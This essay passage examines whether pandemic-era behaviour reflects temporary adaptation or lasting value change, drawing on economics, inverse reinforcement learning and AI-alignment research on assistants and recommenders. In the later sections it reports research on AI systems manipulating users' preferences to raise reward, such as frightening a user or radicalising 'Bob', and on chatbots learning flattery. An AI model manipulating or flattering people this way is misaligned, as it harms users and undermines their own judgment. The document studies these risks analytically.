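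Those figures measure attention, which can change even if values don't, because when half of all articles are about a virus, fewer are about anything else. The Reuters collection ends in March 2020, so it can't show whether privacy later returned to its earlier level in the news as a whole. Politics also affected the counts. In American articles about COVID-19, the share touching on equality rose from about 10 percent to about 40 percent by the summer. The researchers think the protests after the killing of George Floyd may explain the increase.

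Contact tracing shows why the type of change matters. Suppose an app records whom its user meets and warns the user if one of those people tests positive. A woman who would have refused such an app in 2019 installs it in April 2020. She accepts whenever she values the health benefit more than the privacy she would lose, and she values each percentage point of infection risk avoided at 10.

| | 2019 | April 2020 | 2022 |
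|---|---|---|---|
| Infection risk avoided | 0 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Health benefit | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Choice if privacy is always worth 15 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Choice if privacy is worth 15 in 2019 and 4 from 2020 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

In the first case, her ranking of health and privacy doesn't change, and the virus has only made her existing concern for health relevant to a phone app. In the second, she has come to care less about privacy. She makes the same choice in April 2020 in both cases.

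A new value, by contrast, would be something like a sense of duty to warn strangers that she may have infected them. She would then install the app even if it did nothing for her own safety. This duty probably isn't really new, since many people already thought they should warn their friends about an illness, and the app extends this to strangers on a bus. She may also feel no such duty and install the app because her neighbours expect her to, in which case the social value has changed but not her personal values.

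A survey could ask someone whether she supports tracing apps or how important privacy is to her in general. Her answer about the apps would depend on both her values and the state of the epidemic. *Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?*, a journal article on a Dutch panel, similarly distinguishes policy preferences, which can shift quickly in a crisis, from core values formed in childhood. The general question is a better measure of values, but the crisis can affect that answer too. In early 2020, Chinese state television at one point gave 83 percent of its news time to the outbreak, according to Shachat and colleagues. Someone asked about privacy after an evening of such news may be thinking of hospitals, and might answer differently a year later even if her values haven't changed.

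## What behaviour can reveal about preferences when circumstances change

Choices might seem a safer guide to what people want than survey answers, which can depend on that evening's news. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. In the simplest version of this method, called revealed preference, anyone who picks X when Y is also available ranks X at least as high as Y. Economists also check whether a person's choices are consistent. The usual rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, is that someone who picks X when Y is available should not reject X for Y on another occasion.

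Suppose a shopper went to the supermarket in 2019, although delivery was available, and ordered delivery in April 2020, although the supermarket was open. These choices break the rule if the options were the same in both years. But a supermarket visit in April 2020 carried a risk of infection, so it was arguably a different option, in which case the choices don't conflict. The rule doesn't specify how finely to divide the options. An economist who treats every week's supermarket visit as a separate option will never find a conflict, and so will never detect a change in preferences. If the supermarket had been closed in April 2020, the order would reveal nothing about whether the shopper preferred delivery to a supermarket visit.

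### Relations that hold only under the old conditions

A related problem affects the statistical models that governments use to choose policies. Robert Lucas pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models measure decisions people made under particular conditions. People base their decisions partly on what they expect, so when a policy changes their expectations, they decide differently and the measured relationships change too. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies even to a model that described the old conditions perfectly.

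One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. A permanent credit makes equipment cheaper, so companies buy somewhat more of it. If they expect the credit to end soon, they also bring forward purchases they had planned for later. Lucas calculated that a credit available for about one year in six could have roughly 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one, although the multiple depends on how fast companies can adjust. An economist who assumed that companies would treat a temporary credit as permanent would badly underestimate their response.

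In March 2020, shoppers who expected a few weeks of shortages had a reason to buy early. Earlier sales records could not show how strongly they would respond, because nobody was expecting shortages when those sales were made.

Lucas had also noticed that economic forecasters kept refitting their equations and shifting them to match recent errors. He accepted that this worked well for short-term forecasts, but argued that its success did not show how people would behave under different rules. The repaired French electricity forecasts of 2020 did not show this either, since they did not depend on why demand had fallen.

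One remedy is to estimate the preferences behind people's choices and then calculate what people with those preferences would do under new conditions (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, and they have varied too little to show what a cut would do. Researchers estimated consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate the effects of lower rates. The method assumes that preferences stay the same when conditions change. That is a modest assumption for a car tax, but whether it held during the pandemic is disputed.

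### Many reward functions for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of inferring preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation or action is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

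The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. A system that had learned these trade-offs could still rank the remaining routes if many roads closed, while one that only copied past routes would often fail.

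Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions an extreme case in which the reward is zero for everything, so any behaviour is as good as any other.

More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed an observer who knows exactly how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. They also assumed that the person usually takes the better actions but with some randomness. They proved that every reward function that fits has the form

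f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes that action. λ measures the randomness, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person values the next period relative to this one. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum covers all possible next situations. v(s) is how good it is to be in situation s, counting everything that may come later. The observer can choose any values for v, and the formula will give a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

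Suppose a household without an account at an online grocer orders online in 10 percent of weeks and otherwise goes to a store. Its first order creates a permanent account, and from then on it orders online half the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, at least two explanations fit:

- **Reward function A:** a first online order is 2.2 units worse than a trip to the store, and having an account brings no benefit.
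- **Reward function B:** a first online order is 4.9 units worse than a trip to the store, but having an account is worth 0.3 units every week afterwards.

A household with B dislikes placing the first order much more than a household with A does, but sometimes places it anyway for the sake of the account. The two households' weekly choices look identical, however long anyone watches. Cao and colleagues describe this as the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, because a choice reflects both what a person gets now and what they expect to get later.

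### Preferences or mistakes?

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how people turn preferences into choices. Panic buying is a reason to doubt this, because a shopper who stockpiles toilet paper may be sensibly insuring against a shortage or making a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the causes of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that leads from the reward to the action, including biases and errors. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. An obvious response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

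- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever they want most.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever they want least.

A believable pair needs a longer program because it must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the planner would have to include how much stronger this effect is for chocolate than for wine. We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a believable pair from its opposite, in which the shopper hates toilet paper and reliably does what they hate.

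Armstrong and Mindermann prove the mirror-image result for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that believable pairs are more complex, and support this with informal arguments. Watching the person in more situations may not help, because the mirror image fits those too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that a neighbour with a garage full of toilet paper has panicked.

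Smaller errors about the planner also matter. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would choose two apples in 51 days over one in 50. The standard model of impatience, in which a good loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay, cannot produce this pattern. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people discount in other ways, we cannot infer enough about their reward function from their behaviour to work out what would be best for them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred rewards become wrong.

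### Online shopping before, during and after a lockdown

A much simpler model is enough to show the difficulty in 2020. Suppose that 10 percent of a town's grocery orders are online before the pandemic, 60 percent during a lockdown and 12 percent after it. A logit model explains the share p by how much more attractive online shopping is than the store, u:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), or equivalently u = log(p/(1 − p))

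The second expression is called the log-odds. It is 0 when half the orders are online and negative when fewer than half are.

| | Before | Lockdown | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share online | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | 0.41 | −1.99 |

The log-odds rose by about 2.6 in lockdown, and only about 0.2 of that rise remained afterwards. Suppose u is the sum of taste and circumstances, where circumstances include opening hours, delivery times and shoppers' perceived risk of infection. The rise of 2.6 could then come from either part or both. The last column of the table applies if circumstances return to what they were and the change in taste is permanent.

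| Change in taste | Change in circumstances | Share online in lockdown | Share online afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.1 | 60% | 6% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 60% | 12% |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 60% | 29% |
| 2.6 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

All five rows predict the same lockdown figure, so lockdown data alone cannot show how much of the 2.6 came from changed preferences and how much from changed circumstances. People may even have come to like online shopping less, perhaps after weeks of late deliveries, while circumstances pushed them towards it more strongly.

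If circumstances have returned to normal, the 12 percent online share after reopening rules out a large permanent change in taste, but tastes could have changed in lockdown and then changed back. The remaining 0.2 could be a change in taste or a habit that has not quite faded. For example, if each shopper has a 5 percent chance of ordering online after a store purchase and a 55 percent chance after an online one, the online share would fall from 60 percent towards 10 percent and reach about 12 percent by the fifth purchase after reopening.

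The share could also have risen from 10 to 12 percent because shoppers chose more randomly. The logit model measures attractiveness relative to the random part of people's choices, so if shoppers chose about 10 percent less consistently than before, that alone would produce this rise.

### Why more lockdown data does not help

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of evidence. It describes how an analyst should revise the odds between two explanations after seeing data:

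new odds = old odds × P(data | lasting)/P(data | temporary)

The "lasting" explanation is that half of the 2.6 is a permanent change in taste, and the "temporary" explanation is that none of it is. Under both, 60 percent of lockdown orders should be online. A million orders would measure that share precisely, but if 600,000 of them are online, the result is equally probable under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst's odds do not change.

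The lasting explanation predicts that 29 percent of orders will be online after the lockdown, and the temporary one predicts 10 percent. If 12 of the next 100 orders are online, the odds shift by a factor of more than 3,000 in favour of the temporary explanation, assuming the orders are independent. A hundred orders placed after the lockdown are therefore more useful for distinguishing the two explanations than a million placed before it ended.

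Crisis data can help distinguish between the explanations if they predict different behaviour during the crisis. For example, shoppers who have come to prefer online groceries might buy a year-long delivery pass, while those who are only waiting for the stores to reopen pay by the order. But a shopper who expects the lockdown to last a year would also buy the pass. Like the companies in Lucas's example, shoppers respond to how long they think the conditions will last, so buying a pass may reflect that expectation rather than a preference for online groceries.

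### When a change in circumstances does help

Changed conditions can also reveal preferences that stable conditions hide. Suppose the online grocer starts deleting accounts after every order, so that a first order no longer brings any later benefit. A household with reward function A still orders online in 10 percent of weeks, but one with B does so in fewer than 1 percent, because it no longer has a reason to put up with the unpleasant first order. Observers can now tell A from B, which they could not do even after years of data under the old rules.

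Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered two people who are assumed to have the same reward function but who face different consequences for their actions or value the future differently. If the differences are large enough, either their behaviour determines the reward function up to an added constant, which never affects choices, or no single reward function fits both. The result also applies to one person before and after a shock. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

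A lockdown changes the consequences of many actions at once, so it could reveal a lot about preferences. But the theorem requires the reward function to be the same in both periods. Suppose the household has reward function B, and its dislike of a first online order falls by 2.7 units in the same month that the grocer changes its rules. The household will still order online in 10 percent of weeks, and an observer who assumes its preferences are fixed will wrongly conclude that it has reward function A.

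Checking whether one reward function fits both periods partly tests the assumption that preferences stayed the same, but the test is often weak. With n situations and two actions in each, behaviour in two environments provides 2n independent probabilities. The reward function has 2n values, but only 2n − 1 matter because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't affect behaviour. The data therefore provide only one more number than the reward function needs, so many changes in preferences would go unnoticed. The test is stronger when each situation has more actions.

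A failed test is also hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues assume that the person and the observer both know how likely each consequence is, but shoppers in March 2020 had to guess how dangerous a supermarket was. If they guessed wrong, a fixed reward function might not fit their behaviour even if their preferences hadn't changed. The situations and actions must also be the same in both periods, and a reward function for 2019 would not have covered queuing two metres apart.

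Some researchers allow the reward function to change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by adding assumptions, such as that the reward switches as few times as possible. If a fixed taste and changing circumstances can explain the shopping figures, this assumption selects that explanation. This is a reasonable way to choose among possible explanations, but it does not test whether tastes changed.

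### Comparing places and people

Regions that lift restrictions at different times offer better evidence. Suppose customers in a northern and a southern region both place 60 percent of their orders online during lockdown. The north reopens in May and the south in July. In June, the online share is 15 percent in the north and still 60 percent in the south. If the share would otherwise have changed in the same way in both regions, the restrictions account for the 45-point gap.

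However, governments tend to reopen where infections have fallen, so shoppers in the north may also have become less afraid. The comparison would then overstate the effect of the rules by including the effect of reduced fear. It could instead understate the effect of the rules if a national chain cuts its delivery service everywhere once the north reopens. Even without these errors, the 5 points by which the north still exceeds its old level are hard to interpret, because they could come from caution, habit, stores that closed for good or a change in taste.

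Researchers can also compare people in the same place who faced different degrees of disruption, as the London Underground study did with commuters whose stations closed. This assumes that the groups would have changed in the same way without the disruption. During the pandemic, exposure often depended on people's jobs and homes. A nurse and an accountant differed in their risk of infection, but also in hours, income and chances of working from home.

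Such a comparison misses whatever affected everyone. Suppose that a year after the lockdown, the log-odds of online shopping are 0.3 higher than before among people whose local store had closed, and 0.2 higher among people whose store had stayed open. The estimated effect of the closures is the difference, 0.1. This leaves out the 0.2 increase shared by both groups, which would include any society-wide change in values. Comparing regions has the same weakness, since people everywhere saw news of the pandemic.

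*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies how much two or three people in different environments reveal about a reward function. Its results depend on those people sharing the same reward function. If city dwellers already liked online shopping more than villagers did, a researcher comparing the two groups would confuse that difference with the effect of their surroundings.

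### Habit or lasting differences between people

Following the same people over time avoids comparing different kinds of people, but it doesn't by itself explain why people who have done something before are more likely to do it again. James Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons. Doing it may have changed the person or their situation, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or the person may always have been inclined to do it, in which case the earlier behaviour only appears to affect the later behaviour.

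Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. If the urns contain different mixtures, someone who has drawn many red balls will probably draw more, even though the earlier draws didn't change their odds. If the urns start identical and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red makes that person more likely to draw red again.

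Lasting differences between people can look similar to habit in behavioural data. In one imaginary town, 10 percent of people order groceries online 82 percent of the time, the others do so 2 percent of the time, and nobody has habits. In another, everyone is alike, and each person's chance of ordering online depends on whether they did so the week before.

| | Town with different people | Town with habits |
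|---|---|---|
| Average share online | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of ordering online after an online week | 68% | 68% |
| Chance after a store week | 4% | 4% |
| Chance after an online week and then a store week | 38% | 4% |
| Share online in the first week after a lockdown in which everyone ordered online | 10% | 68% |

An analyst with only two weeks of records cannot tell the towns apart. A third week is enough in this example, because in the town with different people, an online order two weeks ago still suggests that someone belongs to the group that likes ordering online. The lockdown distinguishes the towns even more clearly, but only if it does not change tastes. If it made everyone in the first town like online shopping more, the online share there would also stay high.

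Unless a statistical model gives each person a separate baseline, stable differences between people look like habit. In a study of married women's employment, Heckman found that methods that handled these differences badly greatly exaggerated how much past work raised the chance of current work. A fixed baseline can also mislead, because people's unmeasured traits may change over time. In Heckman's data, the unmeasured traits that influenced employment became less correlated with their earlier values as more time passed.

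Even a correct finding of true state dependence does not show whether values changed, because Heckman's definition includes any effect of past experience on preferences, prices or constraints. It covers both a person who still orders online because the site has saved their shopping list and a person who has learned to dislike crowds. Long studies can also lose many participants, as the Australian values survey did.

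### Asking people, and looking at other choices

Researchers can use a survey to ask people how they would shop under conditions that do not exist yet, such as open stores and no risk of infection, without waiting for restrictions to end. Such answers can be useful, as the survey-based forecast of working from home showed.

The method assumes that people can imagine the new conditions and predict their own behaviour. Someone may say during a lockdown that they will never enter a crowded store again because they can't picture one without danger. Questions about values don't require that prediction, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

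Choices outside the area the pandemic disrupted provide a further check. If people came to care more about safety in general, they should also change decisions such as how fast they drive. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts for the town where 10 percent of orders used to be online, assuming other circumstances return to normal.

| Explanation | Just after reopening | A few years later | Unrelated choices |
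|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary adaptation | About 10% | About 10% | Same as before |
| Habit that fades | Well above 10%, then falling | About 10% | Same as before |
| Learning or new equipment | Above 10% | Above 10% | Same as before |
| Lasting change in values | Above 10% | Above 10% | Changed too |

The last column helps distinguish the two explanations above 10 percent after several years, which otherwise look the same. Readers can still misinterpret it, because a change in beliefs can also affect many kinds of behaviour. A person who buys more insurance and keeps a full pantry after 2020 may care more about safety, or may care about it as much as before but now think disasters are more likely.

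The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can explain many apparent changes in taste, including addiction, habits and fashions, once researchers account for prices and income. If this were always possible, no pattern of choices could prove that values had changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such an explanation always exists, because models in which only beliefs change can produce only certain patterns of preference change. To tell whether a change falls outside those patterns, a researcher would need to measure beliefs separately, for example by asking someone with a full pantry how likely they think another pandemic is.

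## Building systems for people whose preferences may be changing

A system that makes recommendations or runs errands has to act before anyone knows why its user's behaviour changed. Suppose a software assistant arranges one evening a week for a woman who used to eat out with friends. In spring 2020 she told it to stop booking restaurants. Restaurants have now been open for months and infections are rare, but she hasn't withdrawn the instruction. If her caution was temporary, the assistant is keeping her from dinners she would enjoy. If she now prefers quiet evenings, booking a table would override a real change in her preferences.

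Suppose a missed dinner is a loss of 2 points for her and an unwanted booking is a loss of 3. If p is the probability that her change is lasting, then for a single evening the assistant should keep the lockdown setting when 3p > 2(1 − p), which means p is above 40 percent.

The two errors probably won't last equally long, though. She will cancel bookings she doesn't want, and the assistant can stop after two cancellations. If it books nothing, she has nothing to cancel, so the mistake might continue for ten weeks. Unwanted bookings would then lose 6 points and missed dinners 20, so the assistant should keep the lockdown setting only if p is above 77 percent.

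### Whose preferences count

If a user's judgment has changed, even an assistant that could read her state of mind perfectly would have to decide which judgment to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The standard model uses a single reward function over situations s and actions a. The extended version adds a set of cognitive states θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how a person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and the person's cognitive state.

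If some way of acting is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the system should act that way. Otherwise the mathematics does not settle what is best, and someone has to choose whose evaluation counts.

A purely temporary adaptation creates no such conflict if the designer counts the risk of infection as part of the situation, because the woman's 2019 and 2020 selves then agree about what to do in each situation. They disagree only if her fear or her tastes have also changed. Because θ combines beliefs with preferences, the model treats someone who overestimates the danger much like someone who has come to prefer quiet.

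Suppose her fear did change in 2020 and has since mostly faded. The table shows how she would rate an evening in 2022 in each of three states of mind.

| Evening in 2022 | As she judged in 2019 | As she judged in spring 2020 | As she judges in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded restaurant | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Outdoor dinner with friends | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| At home | 0 | 5 | 1 |

An obvious approach is to score each evening by her preferences at the time and maximise the total, Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. This favours outdoor dinners, at 4 points a week, unless the assistant can make her easier to please. Suppose an evening of alarming infection news, which she would rate −2, would return her to her 2020 state of mind. Every later evening at home would then earn 5 points. Compared with outdoor dinners, this plan loses 6 points in the first week and gains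 1 in each later week, so it is ahead seven weeks later.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100 and each later one at +100, so converting him is the best plan over three or more steps. For a simple class of cases, they prove that maximising real-time reward always means changing the person if the change raises the average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

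Judging everything by her earlier preferences has different faults. If the assistant used her preferences from 2019, it would always book crowded restaurants, although she now prefers to eat outdoors. If it used those from spring 2020, it would keep her at home and, if it could, frighten her again whenever she began to recover. This rule also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates.

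Judging the assistant by her final view of the whole period gives it even more freedom to influence her, because her earlier objections no longer count. If she ends up frightened, she will approve of all the evenings she spent at home. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it and the chatbot can learn to win them over with flattery.

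They also examine five other rules, which the table applies to the same woman.

| Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Use the judgments she would have had without the assistant | If her fear would have lasted by itself, the assistant serves it |
| Never alter how her judgments develop | The assistant may not reassure her, any more than frighten her |
| Consider only the next step | An alarming headline that she will click on now still qualifies |
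| Pick one state of mind as the correct one | The designer has to decide which of her selves is right |
| Act only if every state of mind she could reach rates the result at least as high as doing nothing | Outdoor dinner fails, because in her 2020 state of mind she rates it 1 and staying at home 5 |

The last rule is the most cautious, and here it only permits leaving her at home. Ignoring the 2020 ratings would make both kinds of dinner acceptable, but someone would have to decide that her fear doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgments about which influence is legitimate. They still see some hope, because when a friend's wishes change, people often help without a theory of which wishes count.

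### Penalising a system for changing people

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), offers a more practical approach. A company would train a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and check the predictions before releasing the recommender. Because nobody can define every harmful change, the method defines a few changes as safe and penalises departures from them. One safe baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is how those preferences would have developed if the user had seen random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

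The tests used simulated users, whose true preferences were known. Each recommender was scored separately on how well the items it led users to choose matched their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if shown random items. The penalised recommender learned to maximise the sum of the three scores.

| Match with | Next step only | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
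|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The penalised system's higher sum is not independent evidence that users were better off, because the system was optimised for that sum. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

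The figures in the table are for recommenders trained with perfect knowledge of how users change. When the recommenders instead trained on a model learned from clicks, the penalised one still did far better on the true measure, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. However, the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17.

In a pandemic, the penalty's effect would depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a customer's initial preferences, the penalty would work against a return to normal for someone who joined during lockdown in April 2020, and against any lasting change for someone who joined in 2019. The random-items baseline can move with events outside the system, but a company could not have estimated it for a pandemic from older click histories.

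Showing users some random items may also limit polarisation. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) mathematically models people whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender shows them, when the recommender is built on the assumption that tastes are fixed. In the model, the less the recommender experiments with other items, the more it can polarise its users.

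### Giving old judgments less weight

Language models learn from people's judgments too. In a common method, direct preference optimization, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the answer they preferred. The method treats a comparison from three years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, change this by minimising

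Σ −γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time of comparison i, T is the present, and γ is between 0 and 1. The quantity hᵢ measures how much more the new model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original model did, and σ turns it into a probability. With γ = 0.95, each step back in time reduces a comparison's weight by 5 percent.

To test the method, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a small language model from Meta, on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One automatic judge chose the preferred answers before a change point, and a different judge chose them afterwards. The researchers then measured how often the trained model agreed with the newer judge on fresh examples. Discounting raised this score by up to 20 percentage points when the judges disagreed about most of the data and the change came late, and it did not lower the score when nothing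 had changed. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting scored above 60 percent, compared with around 55 percent for the standard method, and adding dates to the prompts hardly helped.

These tests all treat the newest preferences as the right ones, so they can't show what happens when preferences change temporarily. Suppose a company has 100 weeks of comparisons and the last 20 come from a lockdown. With γ = 0.95, those 20 weeks carry about 65 percent of the weight. If people's judgments in lockdown contradict their earlier ones, the model will learn the lockdown judgments and keep applying them after reopening, until the company retrains it.

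The theory behind the method makes this problem worse. It recommends γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of quantities the model has to learn and B is an upper limit on the total distance preferences have moved. It assumes the designer knows B. A preference that moves away and then returns has covered the distance twice, so the formula recommends faster forgetting than for a single lasting change, even though the oldest judgments are correct again.

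A more selective method would discount only the preferences that the crisis affected. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) divide a customer's history into periods and assume that preferences are stable within each one. Between periods, something the company can't see, such as a pregnancy, may change a few of them. Their recommender is designed to infer these hidden changes from purchases and limit their effect to the relevant kinds of product, so when a customer starts buying toys, it keeps its estimate of her taste for seafood. In 2020, this method might have let a travel site adjust to closed borders without losing its record of someone's favourite hotels. But the recommender still infers the hidden cause from behaviour, and by default it uses preferences from the latest period to predict the next.

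### Relying less on behaviour

All of these methods learn from people's choices or ratings, and choices can mislead even when nothing is changing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a website to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

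In their model, a user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive side. The reflective side enjoys a limited number of items per visit and then wants to leave. After each item, there is some chance that the impulsive side takes over and the user views another regardless. Suppose the user enjoys five items on average, each worth 2 points, and every item viewed takes time worth 1 point elsewhere.

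| Chance that impulse takes over | Average items viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 14 | −4 |

A company that measures success by time spent will think the site is improving from row to row. At 90 percent, a user who foresees how the visit will go stops coming at all, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. The company in this model wants only its users' happiness, so changing its motives would not solve the problem.

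In the same model, a lockdown could bring such a user back. If the user has little else to do and their time is worth only half a point per item, the 14-item visit is worth 3 points. The user returns and views many items, although neither side of the user likes the site more than before.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards appropriate to an assistant's role rather than simply satisfy one person's preferences. What people choose and say is then evidence about those standards. A good human assistant wouldn't treat an instruction from April 2020 as permanent without checking, and wouldn't frighten an employer to make the job easier. These standards rule out the worst plans in the restaurant example, but they help less in choosing between the restaurant and the outdoor table, and somebody still has to decide what the role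 requires.

A system can ask people about their preferences instead of inferring them from behavior, but answering questions takes time. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tracked 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, planning and risk. An assistant that asked about each one every two weeks would ask its user 1,352 questions a year.

People's answers about their preferences also change over time. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5 percent of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may be real, and some may come from careless or inconsistent answering. The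 estimate leaves out cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings change without the experience. Most participants were also young, single and employed in data annotation or AI training, so the figure may not apply widely.

### Assistants that remember their users

These questions have become more pressing now that AI assistants keep records of their users for months. Li and colleagues used their survey to build a test with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but doesn't say so when she mentions the new job. The assistant reads six months of conversation and must pick the reply that suits her now from five options. One of the other options suits her old preference.

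Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, choosing correctly 52.8 percent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated option 29 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were evenly spread. The difference is small, so models must make many of their errors for reasons other than relying on outdated preferences.

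A follow-up gives clearer evidence by testing two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models often failed to infer the change even though they had all the evidence. People found this easier, and in a check on 60 questions, most annotators picked the intended new preference 87 percent of the time.

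An assistant can also overreact to events. In the survey, more than four-fifths of events did not produce a change of the size Li and colleagues were looking for, so an assistant that revised its estimate of the user's preferences after every event would usually be wrong.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test whether assistants keep serving a short-term interest after it has expired, which is closer to the mistake a lockdown could cause. They built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social media events and had assistants answer questions after an interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. The share of answers that relied on the expired interest ranged from 26 percent, for GPT-5.5 with a written summary of the user, to 51 percent, for the same model with a system that retrieves stored facts by topic. A stored fact about cruises still matches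 the topic of a question about holidays after the cruise is over.

Jiang and colleagues also traced 1,554 interests over 30 days. Users kept returning to 77 percent of them, while 13 percent faded, 8 percent were growing and 1 percent were short bursts. To build the profiles, the researchers required much more evidence for a long-term preference than for a short-term one. A higher threshold filters out passing whims but not a year of lockdown grocery orders. As in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, those orders may be just as likely if the change is temporary as if it is lasting.

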